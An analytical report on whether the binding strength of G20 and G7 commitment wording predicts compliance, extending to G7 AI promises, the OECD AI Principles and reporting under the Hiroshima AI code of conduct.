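Kirton and Rapson (2020), in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, analysed 5,407 scores for individual members on the 277 commitments, which date from 2008 to 2018. Kirton directs the research groups that produced the scores. He and Rapson sorted the verbs into high and low binding, and used a regression to estimate how compliance varied with each feature, controlling for the other features, the year, and members' GDP, GDP per capita and GDP per capita growth.

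| Feature | Difference in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| High-binding verb | +12.33 |
| No mention of developing countries | +9.53 |
| Ministers held a meeting on the same subject | +4.4 |
| Specific date | −15.12 |

The whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in the scores, so the verb is little help in predicting whether a particular government will keep a particular promise. This doesn't refute the 12-point difference, because much of the variation has nothing to do with wording. For example, the European Union and the United Kingdom averaged 85% and Saudi Arabia 56%, although they had all agreed to the same texts.

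Kirton and Rapson caution that the differences may not be causal. They still recommend strong language for important promises because they think it may give leaders a shared sense of urgency. Their data can't distinguish this effect from selection, in which leaders use strong language for what they already plan to do.

The subject of a promise may also affect compliance, which averaged 80% on macroeconomic policy and 67% on trade. The study does not list subject among its controls. If leaders used stronger verbs for macroeconomic policy, the model's estimate of the verb's effect may include some of the difference between subjects.

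Another result suggests that the model may be fitting noise. Compliance appeared to fall as the number of commitments made at a summit increased to 236, and to rise beyond that. The period included only 13 summits, too few to establish such a curve.

### Are there really 5,407 observations?

All G20 members make each commitment in the same words. If a commitment is easy, most of them will keep it, so their scores are not independent tests of the wording. The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors by commitment. Kirton and Rapson do not mention doing this.

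The 2025 G7 scores give an idea of how much this matters. By this reference's own calculation, the correlation between members' scores on the same commitment is about 0.25. The G20 study has about 19.5 scores per commitment. If the correlation is the same there, the number of independent observations is roughly

5,407 / (1 + (19.5 − 1) × 0.25) ≈ 960.

The correct standard error would then be about 2.4 times the unadjusted one, or a little over two points if the scores have a standard deviation of 35 points and half of the commitments are high binding. A 12-point difference would still be far too large to be due to chance, but the 4.4 points for ministerial meetings would be in doubt.

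In *AI for global governance*, Rapson and Kirton later repeated the analysis with 7,940 G20 scores from 2008 to 2021. They report that strong wording raised the probability of compliance by 37% and a date lowered it by 40%, but their type of regression normally gives changes in odds. G20 members fully complied 54% of the time, and raising the odds of that by 37% would bring it to about 62%. Most of the data overlap with the earlier study's, so this is not independent confirmation. Their G7 results, based on 5,994 scores, don't list verb strength among the features that made a difference.

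They also built a tool that predicts whether each member will comply. An ordinary regression was right 67% of the time on data held back for testing. A random forest, a more flexible method, was right 88% of the time for the G7 and 86% for the G20. Always predicting full compliance would be right about 62% of the time for the G7 and 54% for the G20.

The higher figures may be inflated. Rapson and Kirton don't explain how they chose the test data. If they held back individual scores at random, the random forest could have learned how most members did on a commitment and used that to predict the scores of the rest, but nobody has that information at the time of a summit. A fairer test would hold back all the scores from some summits.

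### Why a date goes with lower compliance

Commitments with strong verbs tend to have better compliance and those with dates worse, even though both features make a promise firmer. One reason is that graders can easily tell when a government has missed a deadline, whereas replacing "support" with "will support" hardly changes what the government has to do.

In 2009, for example, G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil-fuel subsidies over the "medium term", which graders took to mean five or six years. Before the end of 2014, graders could accept slow progress. After that, a country needed to have finished, or be about to finish, to get +1. If a country had continued at the same slow pace, its score would have fallen.

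Harder tasks may also get longer deadlines, since leaders rarely need several years for something easy. *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018) used the average score for each commitment, which avoids the problem of counting members separately. Deadlines of a year or less made almost no difference, but compliance was about 12 to 14 points lower for commitments with longer deadlines. Part of that gap may arise because a different government is in office when the deadline arrives.

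Other figures show little or no penalty for dates. In Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018), *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type*, compliance with 17 commitments that had a timeline averaged about 69%, close to the G20's usual level. *G7 France* reports average compliance of 76% for G7 climate promises with a deadline, against 74% for all assessed G7 climate promises. These are simple averages with no controls, but they suggest that the 15-point penalty isn't a general rule.

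The wording score adds one for a firm verb and one for a date. The G20 model predicts compliance about three points lower for a commitment with both than for one with neither. The total score could therefore fail to predict compliance even if the verb and the date each predicted it.

The same data offer weak evidence that built-in checks help. Commitments that included some way for the G20 to hold itself to account averaged 82% compliance, but only four of the 19 that Larionova and colleagues count have a score.

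### Twenty-nine promises on climate change

Looking at one subject removes some of the differences between promises. The manual lists 29 G20 climate commitments from 2009 to 2018, with the binding level and compliance score of each, but doesn't compare the averages. The following figures are this reference's own calculation:

| Binding level | Commitments | Sum of scores | Average score | Compliance |
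|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 7.96 | +0.61 | 81% |
| Low | 16 | 3.66 | +0.23 | 61% |

The gap is 19 points before rounding. If each commitment counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 35 points. High-binding commitments did better at seven of the eight summits that had both kinds, so the gap doesn't come from a few good years.

The exception was a 2010 Seoul commitment worded "We are committed to support", which scored 13%, the lowest of all. It counts as high binding only because of the first-verb rule, and moving it to the low-binding group would widen the gap between the groups to 28 points. A low-binding promise from 2017 to "help overcome institutional and market barriers" scored 95%.

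Some of the high scores come from statements that hardly promise anything. In 2014, leaders said that their actions "will support" sustainable development, economic growth and certainty for business. The manual counts this as three high-binding commitments, which scored 85%, 85% and 90%. Almost any climate policy supports sustainable development in some way. At the same summit, leaders reaffirmed their support for "mobilising finance", which costs money, and the two commitments drawn from that statement scored 55% and 63%. If all five commitments were classed as low binding because they use "support", the overall gap would shrink from 19 points to 13.

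Repetition doesn't explain the gap. The manual assumes that a repeated promise wasn't kept the first time, so having many repeats could lower the average for low-binding promises. But the ten low-binding promises that repeat an earlier one average 65%, compared with 55% for the other six.

The table lists the verb ratings beside the compliance scores, so whoever rated the verbs probably knew how well each promise had been kept. This makes the borderline ratings harder to trust, even if the raters tried to be fair.

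Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, found a smaller difference. Among 21 G20 climate promises since 2015, the seven high-binding ones averaged 77% compliance and the 14 low-binding ones 67%. (One sentence in their introduction reverses this result.) For the G7's 92 climate promises since 1985, the averages were 75% for high-binding promises and 72% for low-binding ones.

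### The 35% figure

Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, reports a much larger difference. Kirton asked whether the G7's compliance had risen because its leaders were promising less, and measured ambition by the strength of the verb. Of the 20 assessed promises from the Kananaskis summit, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78% compliance by December 2025 and the eight unambitious ones averaged 35%.

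Most of this gap comes from the method. Kirton wanted an overall score that rewards ambition, so the calculation halves the compliance rate for unambitious promises before combining the two groups. The manual gives the formula as 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35, or about 61%. Such an index is reasonable, but the 35% is only half the rate at which governments complied with the unambitious promises. Both the report and the manual compare it directly with the 78% for ambitious promises, and the manual calls the result perhaps paradoxical.

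The average for all 20 promises was 75%, so the true figure for the eight unambitious ones is

(20 × 75 − 12 × 78) / 8 = 70.5%.

The real gap is therefore about 8 points, not 43.

The individual scores in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*, allow a closer check. Kirton doesn't say which eight promises were unambitious, but the verbs classed as low binding suggest a set of eight that reproduces the published averages. Those eight average 71%, and the gap is 6 to 7 points. With so few promises, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

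One promise accounts for the entire gap in average compliance between these eight promises and the ambitious group. Leaders said they would "develop a roadmap to promote standards-based markets for critical minerals", and compliance was 25%. The other seven average 78%, the same as the ambitious group.

The roadmap promise would earn four of the six points in the wording score, because it has a firm verb, no condition, a definite result and a named actor. Kirton's method still classes it as low binding, because writing a roadmap is a modest step. The method classes "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature" as high binding, and that promise scored 94%. A government can much more easily point to some action on nature than produce a roadmap it hasn't written.

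The result also depends on which of the manual's lists is used. Four of the eight unambitious promises begin with "we will", which the 2020 list treats as high binding. If those four move to the high group, the gap reverses, because that group's average falls to 74% while the remaining four low-binding promises average 78%.

By June 2026, members had made more progress. Under Kirton's grouping, the final scores average 84% for the ambitious promises and 74% for the rest. The roadmap again accounts for more than half of the gap.

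### The 1996 comparison

Kirton's figures for the 1996 G7 summit in Lyon are more persuasive because they involve no halving. Compliance averaged 78% for twelve ambitious promises and 60% for nine unambitious ones.

But these averages also depend heavily on a few cases. Two of the unambitious promises scored only 25%. One was to enforce UN resolutions on Iraq and Libya, and the other concerned funding for an energy organisation on the Korean peninsula. The other seven averaged 70%. Three ambitious promises scored 100%, including two on budget cuts and inflation, which finance ministries may well have been pursuing anyway.

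Two promises about UN reform make a better comparison because they were similar in subject and probably in difficulty. In one, leaders promised to "continue and reinforce" their efforts, which Kirton rates high. In the other, they promised to "continue to work in partnership" with other UN members, which Kirton rates low. Both scored 57%.

The next table brings the main comparisons together. The gaps use unrounded figures where these are available.

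| Promises | Number | High binding | Low binding | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20, all subjects, 2008–2018 | 277 | – | – | 12 (with controls) |
| G20, climate, 2009–2018 | 29 | 81% | 61% | 19 |
| G20, climate, since 2015 | 21 | 77% | 67% | 10 |
| G7, climate, since 1985 | 92 | 75% | 72% | 3 |
| G7, Lyon 1996 | 21 | 78% | 60% | 18 |
| G7, Kananaskis 2025, interim | 20 | 78% | 71% | 7 |
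| G7, Kananaskis 2025, final | 20 | 84% | 74% | 10 |

In all seven rows, promises with strong verbs have higher compliance than those with weak verbs, but the rows are not independent. Some cover the same promises, and all rely on the same research groups for both the verb ratings and the compliance scores. The G20 evidence that strong verbs go with somewhat better compliance is fairly good. The G7 evidence is weaker, because the largest set of G7 promises shows the smallest gap.

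### Graders who know the wording

In each compliance report, Toronto's analysts start with the text of the promise, define its main words, and set out what a government must do to earn +1, 0 or −1. This is a reasonable way to judge whether governments did what they said. But the standard changes with the wording, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether the wording affected what governments did.

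In the manual's dictionary, "encourage" is a soft commitment that requires no concrete action, "take concrete steps" requires visible new steps, and "ensure" means making certain that something happens. If two governments each gave a speech about testing AI models and did nothing else, the one that promised to encourage testing might get full marks, while the one that promised to ensure it would fail. Grading this way would hide some of the advantage of firm wording.

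Graders can also be stricter than the text. In 2011, the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) noted that its aid to poorer countries had grown from $82.55 billion to $89.25 billion, and said that it would "strive to maintain our efforts". Under the manual's reading, each member had to increase its aid by another 8.1% to comply fully. Most people would say that a government that kept its aid at the same level had maintained its efforts. A government could therefore do everything it had promised and still get a low score, and strict readings like this would make hedged wording look worse than it is.

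Earlier results may influence graders too. Graders following the manual include the average scores of similar past promises in the background section, as a baseline for judging the new result. A grader who has just read that similar promises averaged 54% may be more likely to judge a doubtful case a failure.

Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases. To do so, researchers could give new graders the evidence Toronto has already collected and a neutral description of the intended result, such as "a published roadmap for critical minerals". The graders would not see the original verb or Toronto's score. Other people, who didn't know the outcomes, would rate the strength of the verbs. The final report on Kananaskis runs to 671 pages, much of it evidence about individual countries, so there is plenty of material for this test.

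## What the G7 promised on AI

G7 leaders made no promises about AI before 2018. They have made more than a hundred since, and the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has graded only a handful of them. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) lists the promises up to 2025 and concludes from the grades that governments carry out their leaders' joint promises at home.

| Summit | AI commitments | Main subjects |
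|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Privacy, skills, gender equality, trust in AI |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Sharing research and good practice |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Winning support for the G7's approach |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | Governance, standards, generative AI |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Work, coordination of rules, risk management |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | Use of AI by governments and small firms |
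| Évian 2026 | 10 | Children's safety online |

G7 leaders made no AI commitments in 2020 or 2022. Kirton's published total for Kananaskis is 70, but 22 of those commitments concern quantum technology. Of the other 48, 47 come from the leaders' statement on "AI for Prosperity" and one comes from the chair's summary. The Évian figure comes from *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026).

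The counts depend on judgement. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 23 AI commitments in 2018, while Kirton counts 24. Kirton's 25 for Apulia include two promises that appear twice in the communiqué. Kirton counted 14 commitments on children's safety the day after the Évian summit, then reduced the count to ten six weeks later. The Kananaskis total includes "We will power AI now and into the future" as a full commitment. The totals are therefore a better guide to how much leaders talked about AI than to how much they agreed to do.

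### From risks to adoption

By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments dealt with AI risks, but only eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement mentioned any. "Risk" is broad here, and at Charlevoix it mostly meant privacy, bias, digital security and harm to workers, although leaders also promised to promote industry research on safety.

At Kananaskis, leaders wanted governments and small firms to use more AI. They launched a competition for public-sector projects and a "roadmap" for small businesses. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, criticized leaders for mostly ignoring the governance of the most advanced models. IAI (2025), an Italian research institute, was more positive and called digital policy an exception at a summit where leaders could not agree on a general communiqué. Both assessments can be right,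 since governments can agree more easily on helping businesses than on restricting them.

The Kananaskis statement also makes some promises twice, once in firm wording and once in hedged wording. In the main text, leaders "commit to" publishing a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI, but in the annex they only "intend to deliver" it. They commit to deeper cooperation on exchanging skilled staff, and then "look to further" that cooperation. The year before, they had promised both to "develop a brand" for companies following the Hiroshima code of conduct and to "work towards developing" one. Governments can't keep one version of a promise without keeping the other, so a researcher who entered both as separate observations would understate any real link between wording and behaviour.

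### What leaders wrote at Évian

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Évian summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced AI models on national-security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). AI became a major topic at the summit, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies joined the G7 leaders (Euronews, 2026).

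Yet Kirton finds no AI commitments from Évian beyond the ten on children, and no reaffirmation of what leaders had promised at Kananaskis. Kirton attributes this partly to the United States not having settled its own position on common rules.

This count may be slightly too strict. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and ask a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Kirton's list for 2024 includes a similar request, "We ask our Labor Ministers to develop the action plan", so the 2026 requests should arguably count too. They are very weak, though. The request to the cyber experts would get one point out of six on the wording score, for naming who has to act.

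Bitter argues that the substance of Évian's digital promises made up for their small number, and writes that leaders agreed to share data and carry out impartial evaluations of AI models. But the G7 leaders promised less than that in their statement on children's safety. They wrote that research and policymaking benefit from data sharing and impartial evaluations, and promised to work with others "to support this research and evaluations".

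Bitter's stronger evidence comes from outside the documents. President Macron said after the summit that he expected wider access to leading American models, and later reports described a US-led "trusted partner" programme. If that was the main result, nobody could have predicted it by scoring the summit's texts.

The statement on children stands out because leaders asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026.

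### Nine graded promises

Kirton's average of 92% is based on four promises made between 2018 and 2023. The Toronto group has also graded five more promises from Kirton's list of AI commitments, two from Apulia and three from Kananaskis. The table shows the final grades alongside this report's wording scores.

| Year | Promise | Points earned | Wording score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Commit to" promote "workforce development and reskilling programs" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 | 75% |
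| 2019 | "Will continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | No condition, named actor | 2 | 100% |
| 2021 | "Will aim to rally all partners" around the G7's approach to AI | No condition, named actor | 2 | 94% |
| 2023 | "Task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" by the end of the year | All except the check | 5 | 100% |
| 2024 | "Will work to ensure" that AI promotes inclusion and fair chances at work | No condition, named actor | 2 | 94% |
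| 2024 | "Will also work", with developing countries among others, "towards closing digital divides" | No condition, named actor | 2 | 94% (estimate) |
| 2025 | "Will work with" developing countries "to close digital divides" | No condition, named actor | 2 | 94% |
| 2025 | "Commit to" "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small firms | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, named actor | 4 | 88% |
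| 2025 | "Will" "adopt AI to help build secure, resilient, and affordable energy systems" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 | 88% |

The 2023 grade is hard to trace. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni 2024) covers 20 promises, none of them on AI. The only digital one, to "seek to increase trust across our digital ecosystem", scored 94%. *G7 France* puts digital compliance for 2023 at 97%, the average of 94% and 100%, so the group probably graded the Hiroshima AI process separately, at 100%.

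The G7 plausibly deserved full marks for that promise in any case. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the AI policy organisation CAIDP, the G7 issued principles and a code of conduct in October 2023, and ministers agreed on the wider framework in December.

The 2024 score for digital divides is an estimate, based on the 94% average that *G7 France* gives for that year's digital promises. The promise on AI and work also scored 94%, and it appears to be the only other one graded.

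The four promises with a firm verb average 88% compliance, and the five without one average 95%. In the G20 data, by contrast, compliance was about 12 points higher for promises with strong verbs. Two of the verb ratings are debatable. "Task" counts as firm here because leaders can instruct their own ministers, and "work with partners to close" counts as a promise to try. If either rating were changed, the hedged promises would still have the higher average.

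But nine promises are too few to show that hedging helps. The G7 has eight members, counting the EU, so a promise scores 94% if one member complies only partly and 88% if two do. Most of the differences in the table therefore amount to a single grade. Without the 2018 promise on reskilling, the gap would shrink by more than half.

Toronto's measure of binding level would barely distinguish between these promises. Its first-verb rule rates eight of the nine as high binding because they begin with "commit" or "will", even when the next words are "aim to" or "continue to explore".

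### How a vague promise scored 94%

The 2024 promise on AI and work shows how hedged promises can score so well. Leaders said they would "work to ensure" that AI fosters equal opportunities at work but gave no measure of success, so the graders had to invent one.

The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required a government to take four "strong actions" for the top score. These could include funding research on how AI will change work, adding AI to school lessons, retraining workers, working with companies to create AI-based opportunities, or leading an international summit on the subject. Attending meetings, consulting trade unions and making supportive statements counted as "weak actions".

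A government earned partial compliance, worth half marks, if it took one to three strong actions or at least four weak ones, such as attending meetings. It failed if it did less, acted against the promise, or promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness.

The rules did not require graders to check whether opportunities had become more equal. An announcement during the eleven months being graded was enough, even if the government had planned the programme or agreed the law earlier. Germany's evidence, for example, includes the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. EU negotiators had reached a deal on it in December 2023, six months before the summit.

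In applying the rules to Canada, the grader listed 27 pieces of evidence. Several would count as weak, such as the prime minister's conversations about AI with the leaders of Indonesia, South Korea and Japan, and an announcement that a minister would speak at a forum.

The stronger evidence was mostly about money for business. In the conclusion, the grader named three programmes:

- a fund of up to CAD300 million to help small and medium-sized firms pay for computing power
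- a CAD200 million regional programme to help firms adopt AI, which appears in four separate entries
- a partnership with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, on a data strategy for the cultural sector

The grader did not say which action was the fourth. It could have been Canada's new AI safety institute, which the grader described as protecting workers. But the institute's money came from the 2024 federal budget, which the government presented in April, two months before the summit. It could also have been a CAD79 million investment in an Ericsson telecoms project that was expected to create 190 jobs and 1,200 student placements.

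Canada received a grade of full compliance. This is defensible, because the grading rules covered fairness between regions as well as between groups of people, and the grader argued that cheaper computing would open AI to more firms. But little of the evidence concerns women, minorities or poorer workers getting a fairer chance at a job, so a stricter grader could have given partial compliance.

France was the only member that did not get full marks, though the grader could have given them. It offered AI training to finance ministry staff, funded a workshop expected to create about 30 jobs, and hosted the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where the future of work was one of the themes. A national research institute also signed a partnership with a university, which the grader said would improve access to AI education. All four resemble the rules' examples of strong actions. The grader faulted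 France for not committing significant money or reforming its laws, but the rules required neither.

The promise would have scored 100% if one decision had been more lenient, and 88% if one decision on Canada had been stricter. That 12-point difference is as large as most of the range of scores in the table of nine promises.

### Does 92% mean that leaders keep their AI promises?

Kirton compares the 92% with the G7's average of 78% for all subjects since 1975. But recent summits have much higher scores than early ones, so it is fairer to compare the AI promises with other promises from the same summit. Adding the five later grades leaves the AI figure at about 92%.

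| Summit | Graded AI promises | All graded promises |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% | 79% |
| 2021 | 94% | 90% |
| 2023 | 100% | 96% |
| 2024 | 94% | 92% |
| 2025 | 90% | 80% |

AI promises still score higher, but by 10 points or less since 2021. Scores were close to the maximum in several of these years. In 2023, 12 of the 20 promises in the annual report scored 100% and the lowest scored 75%, which left little room for wording to make a difference.

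The graded promises are also a small and undemanding sample. Nine of the 105 AI commitments from 2018 to 2025 have a grade on Kirton's list or in the later reports. To keep them, governments mostly had to continue funding programmes, talk to partners or support training. Even the most firmly worded promise, to set up the Hiroshima process, was a promise to hold discussions. It is the only one of the nine closely connected to the safety of advanced models.

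The Toronto group has a reasonable case for its method. Its analysts are volunteers who use public evidence, and the group says it receives no direct financial support for the reports. It publishes the grading rules and the evidence for each country so outsiders can challenge a grade, as with Canada and France above. It also invites corrections and will revise scores when new information appears.

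The graders do not give every promise high marks. In the final scores for Kananaskis, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave the promised roadmap for critical minerals only 31%. The AI promise on investment for small firms rose from 75% in December 2025 to 88% by June 2026, when Japan and the United States were still complying only partly.

These are good reasons to trust the grades as a record of government activity, but they don't support Kirton's broader conclusion. A government can be very active on AI without changing its plans to match its leaders' promises.

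Some of the ungraded promises would make clearer tests. At Apulia, leaders said they would launch an action plan on AI and work, and by Kananaskis they were referring to it as an existing plan. At Kananaskis, they told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025, and the ministers produced one at their meeting on 30–31 October. Both promises had a result that anyone could check, and governments kept both, though each only required officials to write a document.

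The 2024 commitment to "deepening coordination" between the members' AI institutes would be a harder test. Several governments had set up these institutes to evaluate advanced models, and the coordination was meant to help them work towards a shared understanding of risk management. To grade the commitment fairly, someone would need to record how closely the institutes were already working together in June 2024, and decide what would count as deeper coordination before looking at what they did next.

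## The OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima code of conduct

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023 deal with AI safety more directly than most of the G7 leaders' own promises, but their provisions mostly set out what people "should" do. Both now have a reporting system. Governments tell the OECD about their AI policies, and companies can publish answers to a questionnaire on how they manage risks. If disclosure puts enough pressure on governments and companies, soft wording might matter less.

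### What an OECD recommendation asks of governments

The Principles are part of a recommendation, which, unlike an OECD decision, has no legal force. According to the notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a recommendation is a political commitment, and other countries expect adherents to "do their best" to implement it. By the end of 2023, 46 countries had adhered: the OECD's 38 members and eight others, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

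Five of the ten principles describe how "AI actors" should behave, meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or running an AI system. The other five cover what governments should do in areas such as research, skills and regulation. Governments take on the first five only indirectly, by agreeing to "promote and implement" them. Ministers revised the text in May 2024, mainly because of generative AI.

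The table applies the wording score to four clauses of the current text:

| Clause | Wording | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a), safety | AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe" | No condition, check | 2 |
| 1.4(b), safety | "Mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate," to override, repair or retire a harmful system | Check | 1 |
| 1.5(c), accountability | AI actors "should", based on "their ability to act", take "a systematic risk management approach" | Named actor, check | 2 |
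| 2.3(b), regulation | Governments "should review and adapt, as appropriate," their rules on AI | Definite act, named actor, check | 3 |

Every clause gets the point for a check because an OECD committee has to report on how countries are implementing the Recommendation. This scoring is generous because the committee doesn't have to grade each country on each clause, and after its next report, due by May 2029, it can wait up to ten years to report again.

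Neither safety clause specifies who has to act. Until 2024, the safety principle also made AI actors responsible for keeping records and managing risks, but that year's revision moved those duties to the accountability principle. The introduction calls on all AI actors to follow the principles "according to their respective roles", but a model's developer and the company that deploys it can still each claim that the other is responsible.

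The clause on retiring harmful systems was new in 2024. In proposing it, the OECD (2024) referred to discussions about humans losing control of AI and described mechanisms to override or shut down such systems "as needed". The adopted clause keeps "as needed" and adds "as appropriate".

### What the OECD found

In the same document, the OECD reviews the first five years and concludes that countries are implementing the Recommendation. It writes that "evidence indicates progress" for each of the ten principles. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. Adherents and the EU had also reported 850 policy initiatives.

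Most of this evidence comes from national officials' answers to a survey that the OECD sends them twice a year. Like the governments' own reports after the nuclear summits, it leaves out what the governments failed to do. It also does not show that the Recommendation made them act. The review's examples include a 2016 French law on the government's use of algorithms and a French research programme that began in 2018, both older than the Recommendation. Other examples are bills that had not yet passed, such as those in Canada and Brazil.

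The 23 jurisdictions in the database that are outside the Recommendation are a crude comparison group. They had reported 170 initiatives, or about seven each, compared with 18 each for the adherents and the EU. But most adherents are rich countries that would probably have had more AI policies anyway.

The number of reported initiatives doesn't follow the strength of the wording either. The principles say only that governments "should consider" investing in AI research, but funding research is popular with governments anyway, and adherents reported about 290 initiatives on it. They reported just over 200 on skills and jobs, where the wording is the stronger "should take steps".

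The OECD also sent adherents a questionnaire. Most respondents were positive about the Principles, but some found them too general to turn into practical measures. Only 17 answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and seven answered the one about its risks.

### Citing the Principles and resembling them

A policy that cites the Principles is better evidence of influence than one that merely says similar things. The review contains both kinds, and a few laws that copy part of the text:

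| Link to the OECD's text | Examples |
|---|---|
| Copies its definition of an AI system | EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention on AI |
| Cites the Principles or draws on them, according to the review | National strategies of Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, Israel's draft policy on AI regulation |
| Resembles them ("largely aligned") | Ethics guidelines in Australia, Colombia, Hungary and Switzerland |

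The categories are hard to separate. The review describes the UK's principles for regulators as reflecting the OECD's, "based on" them and aligned with them. A government can also cite a respected international text to support a policy it had already chosen.

The copied definition is the clearest case of influence, because the EU put the OECD's 2023 wording into binding law. But the definition only specifies what counts as an AI system and contains no commitment to act. Lawmakers found it useful because they needed a common term. Its adoption is therefore not evidence of whether governments carry out clauses with "should", and a study that counted it as compliance would not be measuring that.

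### Who the Hiroshima code addresses

The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code, but it is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Its text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, provides "voluntary guidance" and lists 11 actions that organisations "should follow". Unlike the pledges companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, the code contains no promise by any particular company.

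| Action | What developers should do | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Report publicly on what their systems can and can't do | No condition, definite act, named actor | 3 |
| 4 | "Work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| 7 | Develop and use ways to identify AI-generated content, "where technically feasible" | Definite act, named actor | 2 |

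Under the Hiroshima code, organisations should take all 11 actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which lets them do less where they see less risk. If this wording counts as a condition, actions 3 and 4 each score one point lower.

### The questionnaire

In March 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring companies that chose to follow the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025.

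The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk testing, security, incidents and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD estimated that it would take three to four hours to complete. An organisation could take part if it developed or deployed advanced AI and was in an eligible country (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). Countries were eligible if they belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adhered to the OECD Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers can't report.

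Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. The organisation has to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may remove it from the list of participants if it turns out to have acted differently, but somebody else would have to discover that first.

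In May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler second version, with different questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI.

### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations. The organisations include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many developers of advanced AI have taken part.

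Meta, Mistral AI and xAI have not reported. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Meta and Mistral AI, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, as members of the 17-member task force that helped design the questionnaire. Nine of the 17 have now reported, if Google's reports also cover Google DeepMind.

Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 did so again in 2026. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had all gone more than a year without reporting by the end of November. Whether they broke a rule depends on which text applies. Under the pilot's rules, organisations "must" report every year, but the OECD (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that they "are invited to" update their reports annually. Of the 16 that reported again, only Hitachi and Infosys did so within 12 months of their first report. The OECD was replacing the questionnaire at the time, which probably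 explains some of the delay.

The announcement also lists 56 organisations that had pledged to report using the new version. They all made the same pledge, so differences in wording can't explain who kept it. Comparing the list with the published reports gives these results:

| Organisations | Number | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged and had reported in 2025 | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Pledged but had not reported before | 40 | 10 (25%) |
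| Did not pledge but had reported in 2025 | 9 | 5 (56%) |

Nine more organisations reported without having done either. Overall, 21 of the 56 had kept their pledge after six months. The other 35, including Mistral AI and Amazon, may still do so, because the OECD only encouraged them to report by 1 September and set no final deadline.

Having reported before was a better predictor of reporting than having pledged to. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported again without being on the list of organisations that pledged, while three quarters of the newcomers who pledged had not yet reported. Among organisations with an earlier report, those that pledged were slightly more likely to report again, but with only 25 organisations the difference could easily be chance.

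### What independent readers found

The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 reports and thought the framework was valuable, but they found most answers general and hard to verify.

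Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. They described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. This was partly because the questionnaire often asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models while others covered company-wide policies, so readers could not easily compare them.

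Developers of the largest models often gave less detail than smaller firms, although they had far more staff to write a report. Some mainly linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change or delete. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny prefer to control what they disclose. That is plausible, though a company with a detailed safety report online may see no point in repeating it.

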